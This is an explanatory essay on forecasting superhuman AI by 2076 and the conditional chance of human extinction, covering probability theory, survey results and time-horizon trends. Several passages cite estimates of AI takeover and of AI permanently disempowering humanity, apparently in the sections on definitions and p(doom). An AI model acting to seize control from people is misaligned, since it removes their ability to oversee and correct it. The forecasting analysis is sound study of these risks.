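# The probability of superhuman AI within fifty years and of human extinction if it arrives

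## The two probabilities and what they refer to

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of the people working on it think it could kill everyone. The chance of that happening depends on two probabilities. The first is the probability that superhuman AI will exist within fifty years, from 2026 to 2076. The second is the probability that humans will die out if it arrives.

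The answer to the first question is the arrival probability, and the answer to the second is the conditional extinction probability. It is useful to keep them separate because different evidence bears on each. News of a more capable model should raise a forecaster's arrival probability but may not change the conditional extinction probability. A convincing method for controlling such systems would lower the conditional extinction probability and leave the arrival probability about the same. A single number for AI extinction also would not distinguish between two people who both think it unlikely, one because she expects the technology to stall and the other because he expects it soon and expects it to be harmless.

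### Probability for something that happens once

Some probabilities come from counting, as when an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of houses that burned down last year by the total number of houses. Nobody has a record of past arrivals of superhuman AI to count, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates it with a coin that someone tosses exactly once. If probability is just the share of actual tosses that land heads, that coin's chance of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. Richard von Mises, who defended a version of the counting view, accepted that one particular person's "probability of death" has no meaning, and on his view the probability of human extinction would have none either.

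When forecasters put a number on extinction, they mean a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is on a scale from 0 to 1. The traditional way to define this is with a bet. Your degree of belief in an event is 0.1 if, at a price of 10 pence, you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Nobody would be around to collect on a bet on extinction, so the usual solution is to ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

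These probabilities must still be consistent with one another. Someone who gives 10% to "extinct by 2050" and 5% to "extinct by 2076" is inconsistent, because everyone who is dead by 2050 is also dead by 2076. A bookmaker could offer this person a pair of bets that together lose them money whatever happens. Consistency is a weak test, though, because many absurd beliefs pass it. Calibration is a stronger test. It measures how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true, so about one in ten of the things a forecaster calls 10% likely should happen. Weather forecasts can be checked this way every day, but extinction forecasts cannot. A forecaster's record therefore has to come from other, shorter-range questions, and nobody knows how far such a record carries over to extinction.

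Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the risk at 10–20%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also says anybody who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". The two statements are consistent because a gut feeling is still a degree of belief, and Hinton's complaint is that very little evidence supports it.

To condition on an event is to suppose that it happens and then ask how likely something else is under that supposition. The formula is

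$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)}$$

where $P(A \cap B)$ is the chance that both A and B happen, and $P(B)$ is greater than zero. A fair die lands on 1 with probability one in six. Given that it lands on an odd number, the chance is one in three, because only three faces remain in play. For AI, let B be the arrival of superhuman AI by 2076 and let A be extinction within some stated time after it. Picture 1,000 futures that a forecaster considers equally likely. If 600 of them contain superhuman AI and 60 of those 600 end in extinction, the conditional extinction probability is 10%, even though only 60 futures in the whole thousand go that way. Supposing is also different from expecting. A person can think superhuman AI has a 1% chance of arriving and still hold that, if it did, extinction would be a coin flip.

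### What counts as arrival

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive define it in different ways. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition requires only that someone could build such machines, whether or not anyone adopts them. Another large source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines using numerical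 limits. Superintelligence has no agreed definition, but people generally use the word for AI far beyond the best humans.

| Term | Whom the AI must beat | At what | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | The best humans | Nearly all cognitive tasks | No limit |
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task, with no exception for physical ones | Less than a human worker |
| AGI, as the panel defines it | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Up to five times human labor |
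| Superintelligence | The best humans, by a wide margin | Nearly all cognitive tasks | No limit |

The panel's AGI is an easier target than superhuman AI because the machine is compared with a professional in the top tenth, not the best in the world, and may fail at a tenth of the tasks. HLMI is easier than superhuman AI in that the machine is compared with ordinary workers, but harder in that it must also do physical work, and do it cheaply. So a system could outthink every living scientist years before a robot could wire a new house for less than an electrician charges. The survey question closest to superintelligence was about AI "vastly better than humans". The median respondent gave that a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty, so many researchers see a gap between the two thresholds.

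Small changes of wording can matter more than any of this. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of respondents when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, again counting feasibility and not adoption. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The same survey therefore puts the chance of arrival within the fifty-year window, which ends in 2076, above 50% on one wording and below 50% on the other. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the occupation group may have given later dates because it thought through particular jobs first. They also point out that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The HLMI figure is therefore already a conditional probability, and the plain chance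 of arrival by 2076 is lower because it must allow for wars and other disasters.

The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. This forecast depends both on what machines can do and on how readily the experts will accept that they have reached AGI. If the panelists do agree, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050. Looser uses of the term give much earlier dates. For example, Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) links to a story in which Nvidia's chief executive declares that AGI has already arrived.

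### What counts as the disaster

Extinction is the death of all humans, though some forecasting questions allow for a few thousand survivors. A global catastrophe is much smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines it as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. With a world population of just over 8 billion, that means more than 800 million deaths, which would be worse than anything in recorded history but would still leave about 7 billion people alive.

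Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the three terms in one respect, because it can include events that kill nobody. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares the definitions in use by philosophers and others. Nick Bostrom's includes both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Toby Ord's is simply the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include a worldwide dictatorship that advanced technology makes permanent, or a future in which AI systems keep people alive but never again let them decide anything important. Either could be an existential catastrophe without being a global one.

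The word "permanent" is a problem for forecasters. Greaves points out that someone who lives through the takeover can't know for certain that the dictatorship will never fall, so on some definitions nobody could say at the time whether the catastrophe had happened. People also dispute whether replacing humans with other beings would be a catastrophe. Greaves argues that it need not be, provided those beings are also intelligent and sentient. It would still be extinction in the sense used here, the death of all humans, which is the most clearly defined of the three outcomes.

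Surveys often combine extinction with other outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as a single outcome, so a respondent's answer gives only an upper limit on their probability of extinction alone. Across three wordings of the question, the median answer was 5% for future AI advances causing such an outcome, 5% for the same thing within the next 100 years, and 10% for it happening because humans could not control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so the third probability cannot be higher than the first. No respondent saw more than one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but one person could not consistently hold all three median views.

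Other researchers use an even lower threshold. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of a study of 272 experts, uses "catastrophic" for more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a bad enough year of cybercrime could cause), or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years.

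### Two people who both say 10%

In conversation, people often merge these probabilities into p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The deadline and the condition also vary. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post that argues for dropping the term, lists among its possible meanings the chance that AI kills us within 5–10 years, the chance that it does so within 80–200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after AGI or superintelligence arrives, given that it does.

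Two estimates of about 10% can refer to different events, deadlines and conditions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the probability of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The median expert on the forecasting panel gives a 10% probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow.

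Suppose a panelist who holds the median view also thinks that rapid progress has a one-in-four chance and that one in five such catastrophes would leave no survivors. Both of those numbers are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 futures, 250 would contain rapid progress, 25 of those would contain the catastrophe, and 5 would end in extinction before 2100. Hubinger's figure implies more than 100 extinctions per 1,000 futures, all within ten years. Both people would give their estimate as "ten percent", but their probabilities of extinction by this route differ by at least a factor of twenty.

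Two people can also give very different values for p(doom) while expecting much the same outcome. A commenter on the post *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Both expect AI to take control away from humans permanently, and neither thinks it likely to kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and Bob doesn't, so they argue as if their forecasts differed. According to another post, *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, one person can hold both a p(doom) of 20% and a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe, if they don't think it so terrible for humanity to keep the Solar System while AIs take the rest of the reachable universe.

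Even one careful person can have several such numbers. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* diagrams the separate estimates of Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI. Any of the three could be quoted as his p(doom), but none is a probability of extinction, since even the death of "most humans" leaves some alive.

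*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records a further objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI. He thinks a useful number has to be conditional on what people do. A 10% risk if governments step in is a very different danger from a 10% risk if nobody changes course. He adds that people with the same number may have wildly different models of how the world works.

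### Doubt about the model itself

Any forecast this uncertain has to distinguish parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model you take to be right, from model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model or argument that yields a probability is itself right. If you toss a coin that may be bent, you don't know its chance of landing heads, but you know you are tossing a coin, and a few hundred tosses will bring you close to the right number. This is parameter uncertainty. If a stranger behind a screen calls out heads and tails and tells you he is tossing a coin, you also face model uncertainty, because he may be reading from a list. More results don't resolve this in the same way, since a list that starts out looking like coin tosses can continue in any way. Model uncertainty matters most when a model gives an extreme probability. If you trust the stranger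 and take the coin to be fair, thirty heads in a row has a chance of about one in a billion. If you allow one chance in a thousand that he has a list, and suppose that one such list in a hundred is all heads, the chance rises to about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that he is reading from a list. In forecasts of superhuman AI, the speed at which AI systems are improving is a parameter, and researchers can measure it ever more precisely. Whether that kind of improvement ends in superhuman AI, and whether superhuman AI would be able and inclined to kill everyone, are questions about the model, and a better measurement of the speed won't settle them.

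## Combining the chance of arrival with the chance of extinction

To get the chance that superhuman AI ends the human species by some year T, multiply the two probabilities:

$$P(\text{extinction by } T) = P(\text{arrival by } T) \times P(\text{extinction by } T \mid \text{arrival by } T)$$

The chance that superhuman AI arrives and extinction follows is the chance of arrival multiplied by the chance of extinction given arrival, which is the formula for conditional probability rearranged. For example, a 60% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of extinction given arrival give a 6% chance of both. This figure covers only extinction after superhuman AI has arrived. The risk of extinction from a war fought with weaker AI, or from a plague that someone engineered with its help, would have to be added separately.

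Both factors also have to refer to the same arrival. In a survey after a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 if it did. The product is 0.13%. Hadshar, who co-wrote the analysis of the results, reports that the same people's median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.225%. For the experts on AI the product is 20% × 6% = 1.2%, against a direct answer of 2%. The direct answers ought to be somewhat higher, because AGI could also arrive between 2070 and 2100. (Multiplying two medians is a bit rough in any case, since the person with the median view on one question may not have it on the other.)

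The 13% depends heavily on the definition, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or something that transformed the world as much. According to Hadshar's companion analysis of arrival dates, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance, on a different tournament question, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. That is a higher chance by an earlier date. Multiplying the 1% by a probability from the Bostrom question would combine forecasts about two different things.

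### Early and late arrivals

The simple product hides the arrival date. An arrival in 2030 leaves 46 years for extinction to happen before 2076, and an arrival in 2074 leaves two. The full formula takes account of this:

$$P(\text{extinction by } T) = \int_{\text{now}}^{T} f(t)\, q(t,\, T-t)\, dt$$

Here f(t) is the density of arrival dates, so f(t) dt is the chance that superhuman AI arrives in a short interval dt around time t, and q(t, T−t) is the chance that extinction follows within the remaining T−t years. You can do the same sum in a spreadsheet with one row per year, by multiplying the chance of arrival in each year by the chance that extinction follows by 2076, then adding up the rows. The simple product gives the same total if its second factor is the average of q over all arrival dates up to T, weighted by how likely each date is.

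A late arrival adds less to the chance of extinction by 2076, and how much less depends on when the danger comes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, divides the danger into two kinds. Step hazard comes from building a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. State hazard comes from having such a system in the world, and it builds up month by month. Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, but the same division works for extinction. If nearly all the danger is step hazard, an arrival in 2070 is almost as likely to kill everyone by 2076 as an arrival in 2030, but if the danger is mostly state hazard, the 2070 arrival adds very little.

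The 2022 forecasters seem to disagree about how the danger would change over time. Given AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster put extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. If AGI arrived in 2050 and the yearly danger stayed constant, a 1% risk over the first fifty years would become 3% over 150 years, as the superforecasters forecast. On the same assumption, the experts' 6% by 2100 would become 17% by 2200, but they said 7%, so they apparently expect most of the danger in the first few decades. The question didn't specify a cause of extinction, so some of the superforecasters' later risk may be unrelated to AI.

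### A worked example

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel provides an arrival curve, though its question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert's 80% chance before 2100 comes with a spread of dates in case it does happen: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives an arrival probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year 2076 is 11 years into the 35-year gap between 2065 and 2100, so a straight line between those two points gives

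$$60\% + 20\% \times \tfrac{11}{35} \approx 66\%$$

The straight line is a guess, but no other shape could take the answer below 60% or above 80%.

A forecast of what a panel will say differs slightly from a forecast of the event itself. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes this point about another of the panel's questions. If the panelists have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong in either direction, someone who gives an 80% chance that they will agree AGI exists must give an 87.5% chance that it does exist. But the panel's AGI is easier to achieve than superhuman AI, which lowers the arrival probability. The 66% is good enough to show how the arithmetic works.

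The table multiplies the chance of arrival by three values for the probability of extinction if superhuman AI arrives. The last column assumes that any extinction would happen ten years after arrival, so it counts only arrivals by 2066. The same straight line puts the chance of arrival by then at 61%.

| Chance of extinction given arrival | Extinction by 2076, no lag | Extinction by 2076, ten-year lag |
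|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.33% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 33% | 30% |

The lag reduces the estimate by less than a tenth, because the panel expects few arrivals between 2066 and 2076. Spreading the risk over a longer period reduces it more. If the 5% is spread evenly over the fifty years after arrival, the risk is 0.1 percentage points a year. On the panel's curve, arrivals before 2076 come an average of about 29 years before that date, so the chance of extinction by 2076 is about 1.9% instead of 3.3%.

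### If waiting makes AI safer

So far q has depended on the time left after arrival. It may also depend on the arrival date itself, because a later arrival leaves more time to work out how to control such a system. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this as steady decay:

$$P(t) = p_0\, e^{-rt}$$

where p₀ is the chance of extinction if someone launched superintelligence today, t is the number of years until the launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Binder uses the same form in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), with an example in which the risk falls by 10% a year.

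If that decline is applied to the panel's curve, with an invented starting risk of 50% and extinction soon after launch if it comes at all, an arrival in 2039 would carry a 13% risk and an arrival in 2065 less than 1%. The total risk over all arrivals up to 2076 is about 7%, compared with 33% if the risk stays at 50%. Arrivals before 2039 account for about three quarters of that 7%, though they are less than a third of the arrivals in the window. If safety work cuts the risk by only 2% a year, the total is 22%. A forecaster who thinks q is falling therefore needs to know how fast, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

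The decline might also be unsteady, or not happen at all. Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest once there is a system to test, in which case earlier years of waiting would reduce the risk less than the formula implies. He also warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. In Gan's model, slowing down does not by itself reduce the step hazard, and it adds months of exposure to the state hazard, so the extra time helps only if researchers use it to develop protections.

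The Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 1% if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, while in the slow one it is still only a capable assistant and may not become superhuman for decades. The 1% is lower partly because superhuman AI might not exist by 2050, so the gap between the two estimates doesn't measure how much speed alone changes q.

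### Converting between time windows

Forecasts come with different deadlines, and comparing them means converting one window into another. The usual method assumes a constant hazard rate, where the hazard rate is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance over T years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

The same formula works by the month. Gan's example is a hazard of 1% a month for a year, which adds up to 0.12 but gives a probability of about 11%, since a catastrophe that has already happened in March can't happen for the first time in June. To go from a probability P₁ over T₁ years to a probability P₂ over T₂ years, use

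$$P_2 = 1 - (1 - P_1)^{T_2/T_1}$$

The 2022 tournament allows a test, because its forecasters gave the chance of extinction by AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A fall in population below 5,000 counted as extinction. The forecasters finished in October 2022, so the windows are roughly 8, 28 and 78 years. The table works backwards from each group's answer for 2100.

| Deadline | Experts' median | Constant hazard predicts | Superforecasters' median | Constant hazard predicts |
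|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.31% | 0.0001% | 0.04% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| 2100 | 3% | (starting point) | 0.38% | (starting point) |

A constant hazard matches the experts' 2050 figure almost perfectly, but this is partly luck, because their very low risk before 2030 cancels out the higher risk between 2030 and 2050. The same assumption gives about fifteen times the experts' risk by 2030, more than four times the superforecasters' risk by 2050, and hundreds of times the superforecasters' risk by 2030. Both groups evidently expect the hazard to rise. The superforecasters' answers imply about 0.0015% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.007% a year after that. The experts' answers imply 0.0025% a year before 2030, 0.054% a year from then until 2050, and 0.039% a year after that.

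Given the integral, we should expect the hazard to rise. Superhuman AI can't cause extinction before it exists, so the hazard should start tiny and grow as arrival becomes more likely. If most of the danger comes from the step to superhuman AI, the hazard should eventually fall again, as the experts' hazard does. A constant rate suits risks like house fires, where the danger is much the same every year.

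The method is still usable when the two windows are of similar length. For the fifty years from 2026 to 2076, assuming a constant hazard turns the experts' 3% by 2100 into 1.9%, while using their separate rates for each period gives 2.1%. For the superforecasters, the two results are 0.24% and 0.21%. The method is much less reliable when it extends a short window to fifty years. Gan cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts catastrophe at 75% over an eighteen-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The implied hazard of nearly 8% a month would make catastrophe practically certain if it continued for fifty years, but the 75% covers only one dangerous transition, not the decades after it.

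### Applying a condition twice

Longer chains of probabilities are easy to get wrong, because each number has to be conditional on everything before it. A 2015 calculation using a survey of AI researchers multiplied a 70% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 50% chance that superintelligence follows and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, to get 3.5%. But the 10% was the chance of catastrophe given human-level AI, whether or not superintelligence follows. It already accounts for the possibility that superintelligence never comes, so multiplying by 50% counts that possibility twice. The correct product is 70% × 10% = 7%.

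Out of 1,000 possible futures, human-level AI arrives in 700, and 70 of those end in catastrophe. Superintelligence follows in 350 of the 700. If all 70 catastrophes are among those 350, the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence is 20%. A calculation that includes the 50% chance of superintelligence following human-level AI must therefore use 20% as the chance of catastrophe, and 70% × 50% × 20% gives the same 7% as 70% × 10%.

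The survey's wording confirms this. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, told respondents to assume that HLMI, which they defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, "will at some point exist". They then asked about its overall long-run effect on humanity. The question doesn't mention superintelligence, but the paper reports the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", which makes the mistake easier to understand.

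The 2015 figures were also only approximate. Among the most-cited AI researchers surveyed, the median respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2070 and superintelligence a 50% chance of following within thirty years. Their average probability of existential catastrophe was 8%, so the product is 90% × 8%, or about 7%. Multiplying by the 50% as well would be wrong and would again halve the result. Across all the groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed, the average was 18% and the 90% date was 2075, which gives about 16%. Neither product is a chance of extinction by the 2070s, because the question was about existential catastrophe and set no deadline.

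## Estimating when superhuman AI will arrive

Researchers have four main ways to estimate the probability that superhuman AI will arrive by 2076. They can count the years people have spent trying to build it, work out how much computing power it would need, ask experts, or extend a measured trend. The estimates range from about 15% to well over 90%, and the lowest come from a method that leaves out nearly everything AI can already do.

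### Counting years of failure

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect of something that has failed to happen every time so far. Suppose people have tried n times without success, and that before the first attempt every chance of success from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible. The chance of success on the next attempt is then 1/(n+2), and the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

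$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

The field of AI began at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as one attempt, 70 attempts had failed by 2026, and the chance of success in the fifty years to 2076 is 50/121, or about 41%.

Someone applying the rule in 1956, with no failures to count, would have estimated a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 98% chance within fifty years, which is far too confident. The estimate also depends on the year from which failures are counted. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognizing images, gives a 77% chance of success within fifty years.

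Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced Laplace's starting assumption with a first-year chance based on how other ambitious research efforts have gone. If that chance is p, the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{m}{\tfrac{1}{p} - 1 + n + m}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case where p, the first-year chance, is one half. If p is 1 in 300 instead, the fifty-year probability falls to 12%, and values of p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 give 4% to 23%.

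Davidson was forecasting AGI, by which he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He also tried counting attempts in researcher-years and in computing power instead of calendar years, which makes an early arrival more likely because both have grown so fast. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), a shorter companion piece, gives 20% by 2100, with a range of 5–35%. A straight line between the two central estimates passes through about 15% in 2076.

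These estimates take into account how long AI research has gone on and how much funding it has had, but not what AI systems can do. They count a year in which AI systems learned to write working software as a failure, just like a year with no progress. It is also unclear what counts as an attempt, because AGI research is continuous and doesn't divide naturally into yearly tries. A forecaster can start from a number like 15%, but should revise it substantially based on the evidence of the past few years.

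### Computing power and the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra then forecast how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and how fast cheaper chips and bigger budgets would increase the computation a developer could afford. Her forecast date was the first year in which a developer could afford enough.

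Cotra based her estimates of the computation required on biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person who has lived for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, has used about 10²⁴ operations to become a competent adult. This was her lowest estimate. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed over evolution. She spread her probability over these and several values in between, and got a median arrival date of about 2050. In 2022, she moved it to about 2040.

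Developers passed 10²⁴ operations in a single training run in 2022 without producing transformative AI, so the lowest anchor was too low, at least for the algorithms of the time. The lowest and highest anchors are seventeen powers of ten apart, and the estimated date depends mostly on how much weight forecasters give each anchor, which they can't determine from biology.

Later models have kept Cotra's structure but not her comparison to the human brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one that estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it would take before a leading AI company would rather fire its programmers than give up AI for coding. The estimate is based on how well AI systems already write code. Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also forecasts from measured performance.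 In early 2026 she said her predictions from a month earlier were already too slow, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*.

### Surveys

The next table gives the year by which each group estimated a 50% chance of arrival. The first row is Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the last is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

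| When | Who answered | What has to arrive | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups, including the most-cited AI researchers | A machine that does most human jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Fall 2023 | 1,714 published AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Fall 2023 | 774 published AI researchers | The same for every occupation | 2116 |
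| Start of 2025 | 421 volunteer forecasters | The same for every task | 2030 |
| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | AI that could fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | The panel's experts | Agreement by most panelists that AGI exists | About 2057 |

The panel's date is about 2057 and not 2050 because it also counts the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive before 2100.

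The dates depend a great deal on who answers. The 421 forecasters and the 1,714 researchers used practically the same definition of HLMI, but their dates are seventeen years apart. The research group Epoch AI describes the 421 as mostly junior and recruited largely through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which follows AI progress. The 59 leaders were attending a small summit on existential risk. None of them gave a 50% date later than 2045, and 73% gave one before the end of 2035. But people who expect AGI to take a century have less reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, so a survey of safety leaders will miss most people who hold that view.

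Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was to exist by three fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The first method put HLMI 17 years away and the second 34. Grace and colleagues gave the two methods equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

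Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect. The occupation group gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which implies about 30% by 2076 by linear interpolation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years between the two wordings. Before answering, the occupation group had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to go. Their date of 2116 is better than the task group's 2047 if working through examples helps people notice real obstacles, but worse if it makes them think about whether hospitals would buy the machines, when the question was only whether someone could build them. The most common suggestions for the last job to go were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest, which is some evidence against the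 later date.

Forecasts have also moved earlier. The forecast date for all tasks moved from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 forecasts, then to 2047 in 2023. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster on its panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expected it in 2047. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions differ, which could account for part of the change.

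### Extending the time-horizon trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure behind many recent trend forecasts. METR, where they worked, pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is

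$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where t is the time a skilled human needs, k sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the AI itself usually finishes much faster than the human. Nor is every task of that length a coin flip. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

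The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it had doubled about every seven months. The table projects the horizon forward from 27 hours at both rates.

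| Length of task | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Fall 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | Spring 2030 | Summer 2033 |

Even at the slower rate, AI could do a whole career's worth of connected work by 2033, with more than forty years of the window left. Measurement error hardly matters on this scale. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error could still put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that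 would shift the date by 1.2 doublings, or about four months.

A fifty-year forecast depends much more on whether an AI with a very long time horizon would be superhuman. METR warns against assuming that it would be. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a computer can score. The humans it times are new to the project, so they work more slowly than someone who knows it well. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

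In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody can say whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as going from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks. If Lewis is right, a straight line on METR's chart doesn't show that AI is improving steadily, and a bend wouldn't show that it had stalled.

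### AI that speeds up AI research

Trend lines assume that progress continues at a constant rate, but AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, tries to account for this in forecasting two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and is close to superhuman AI as defined here. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

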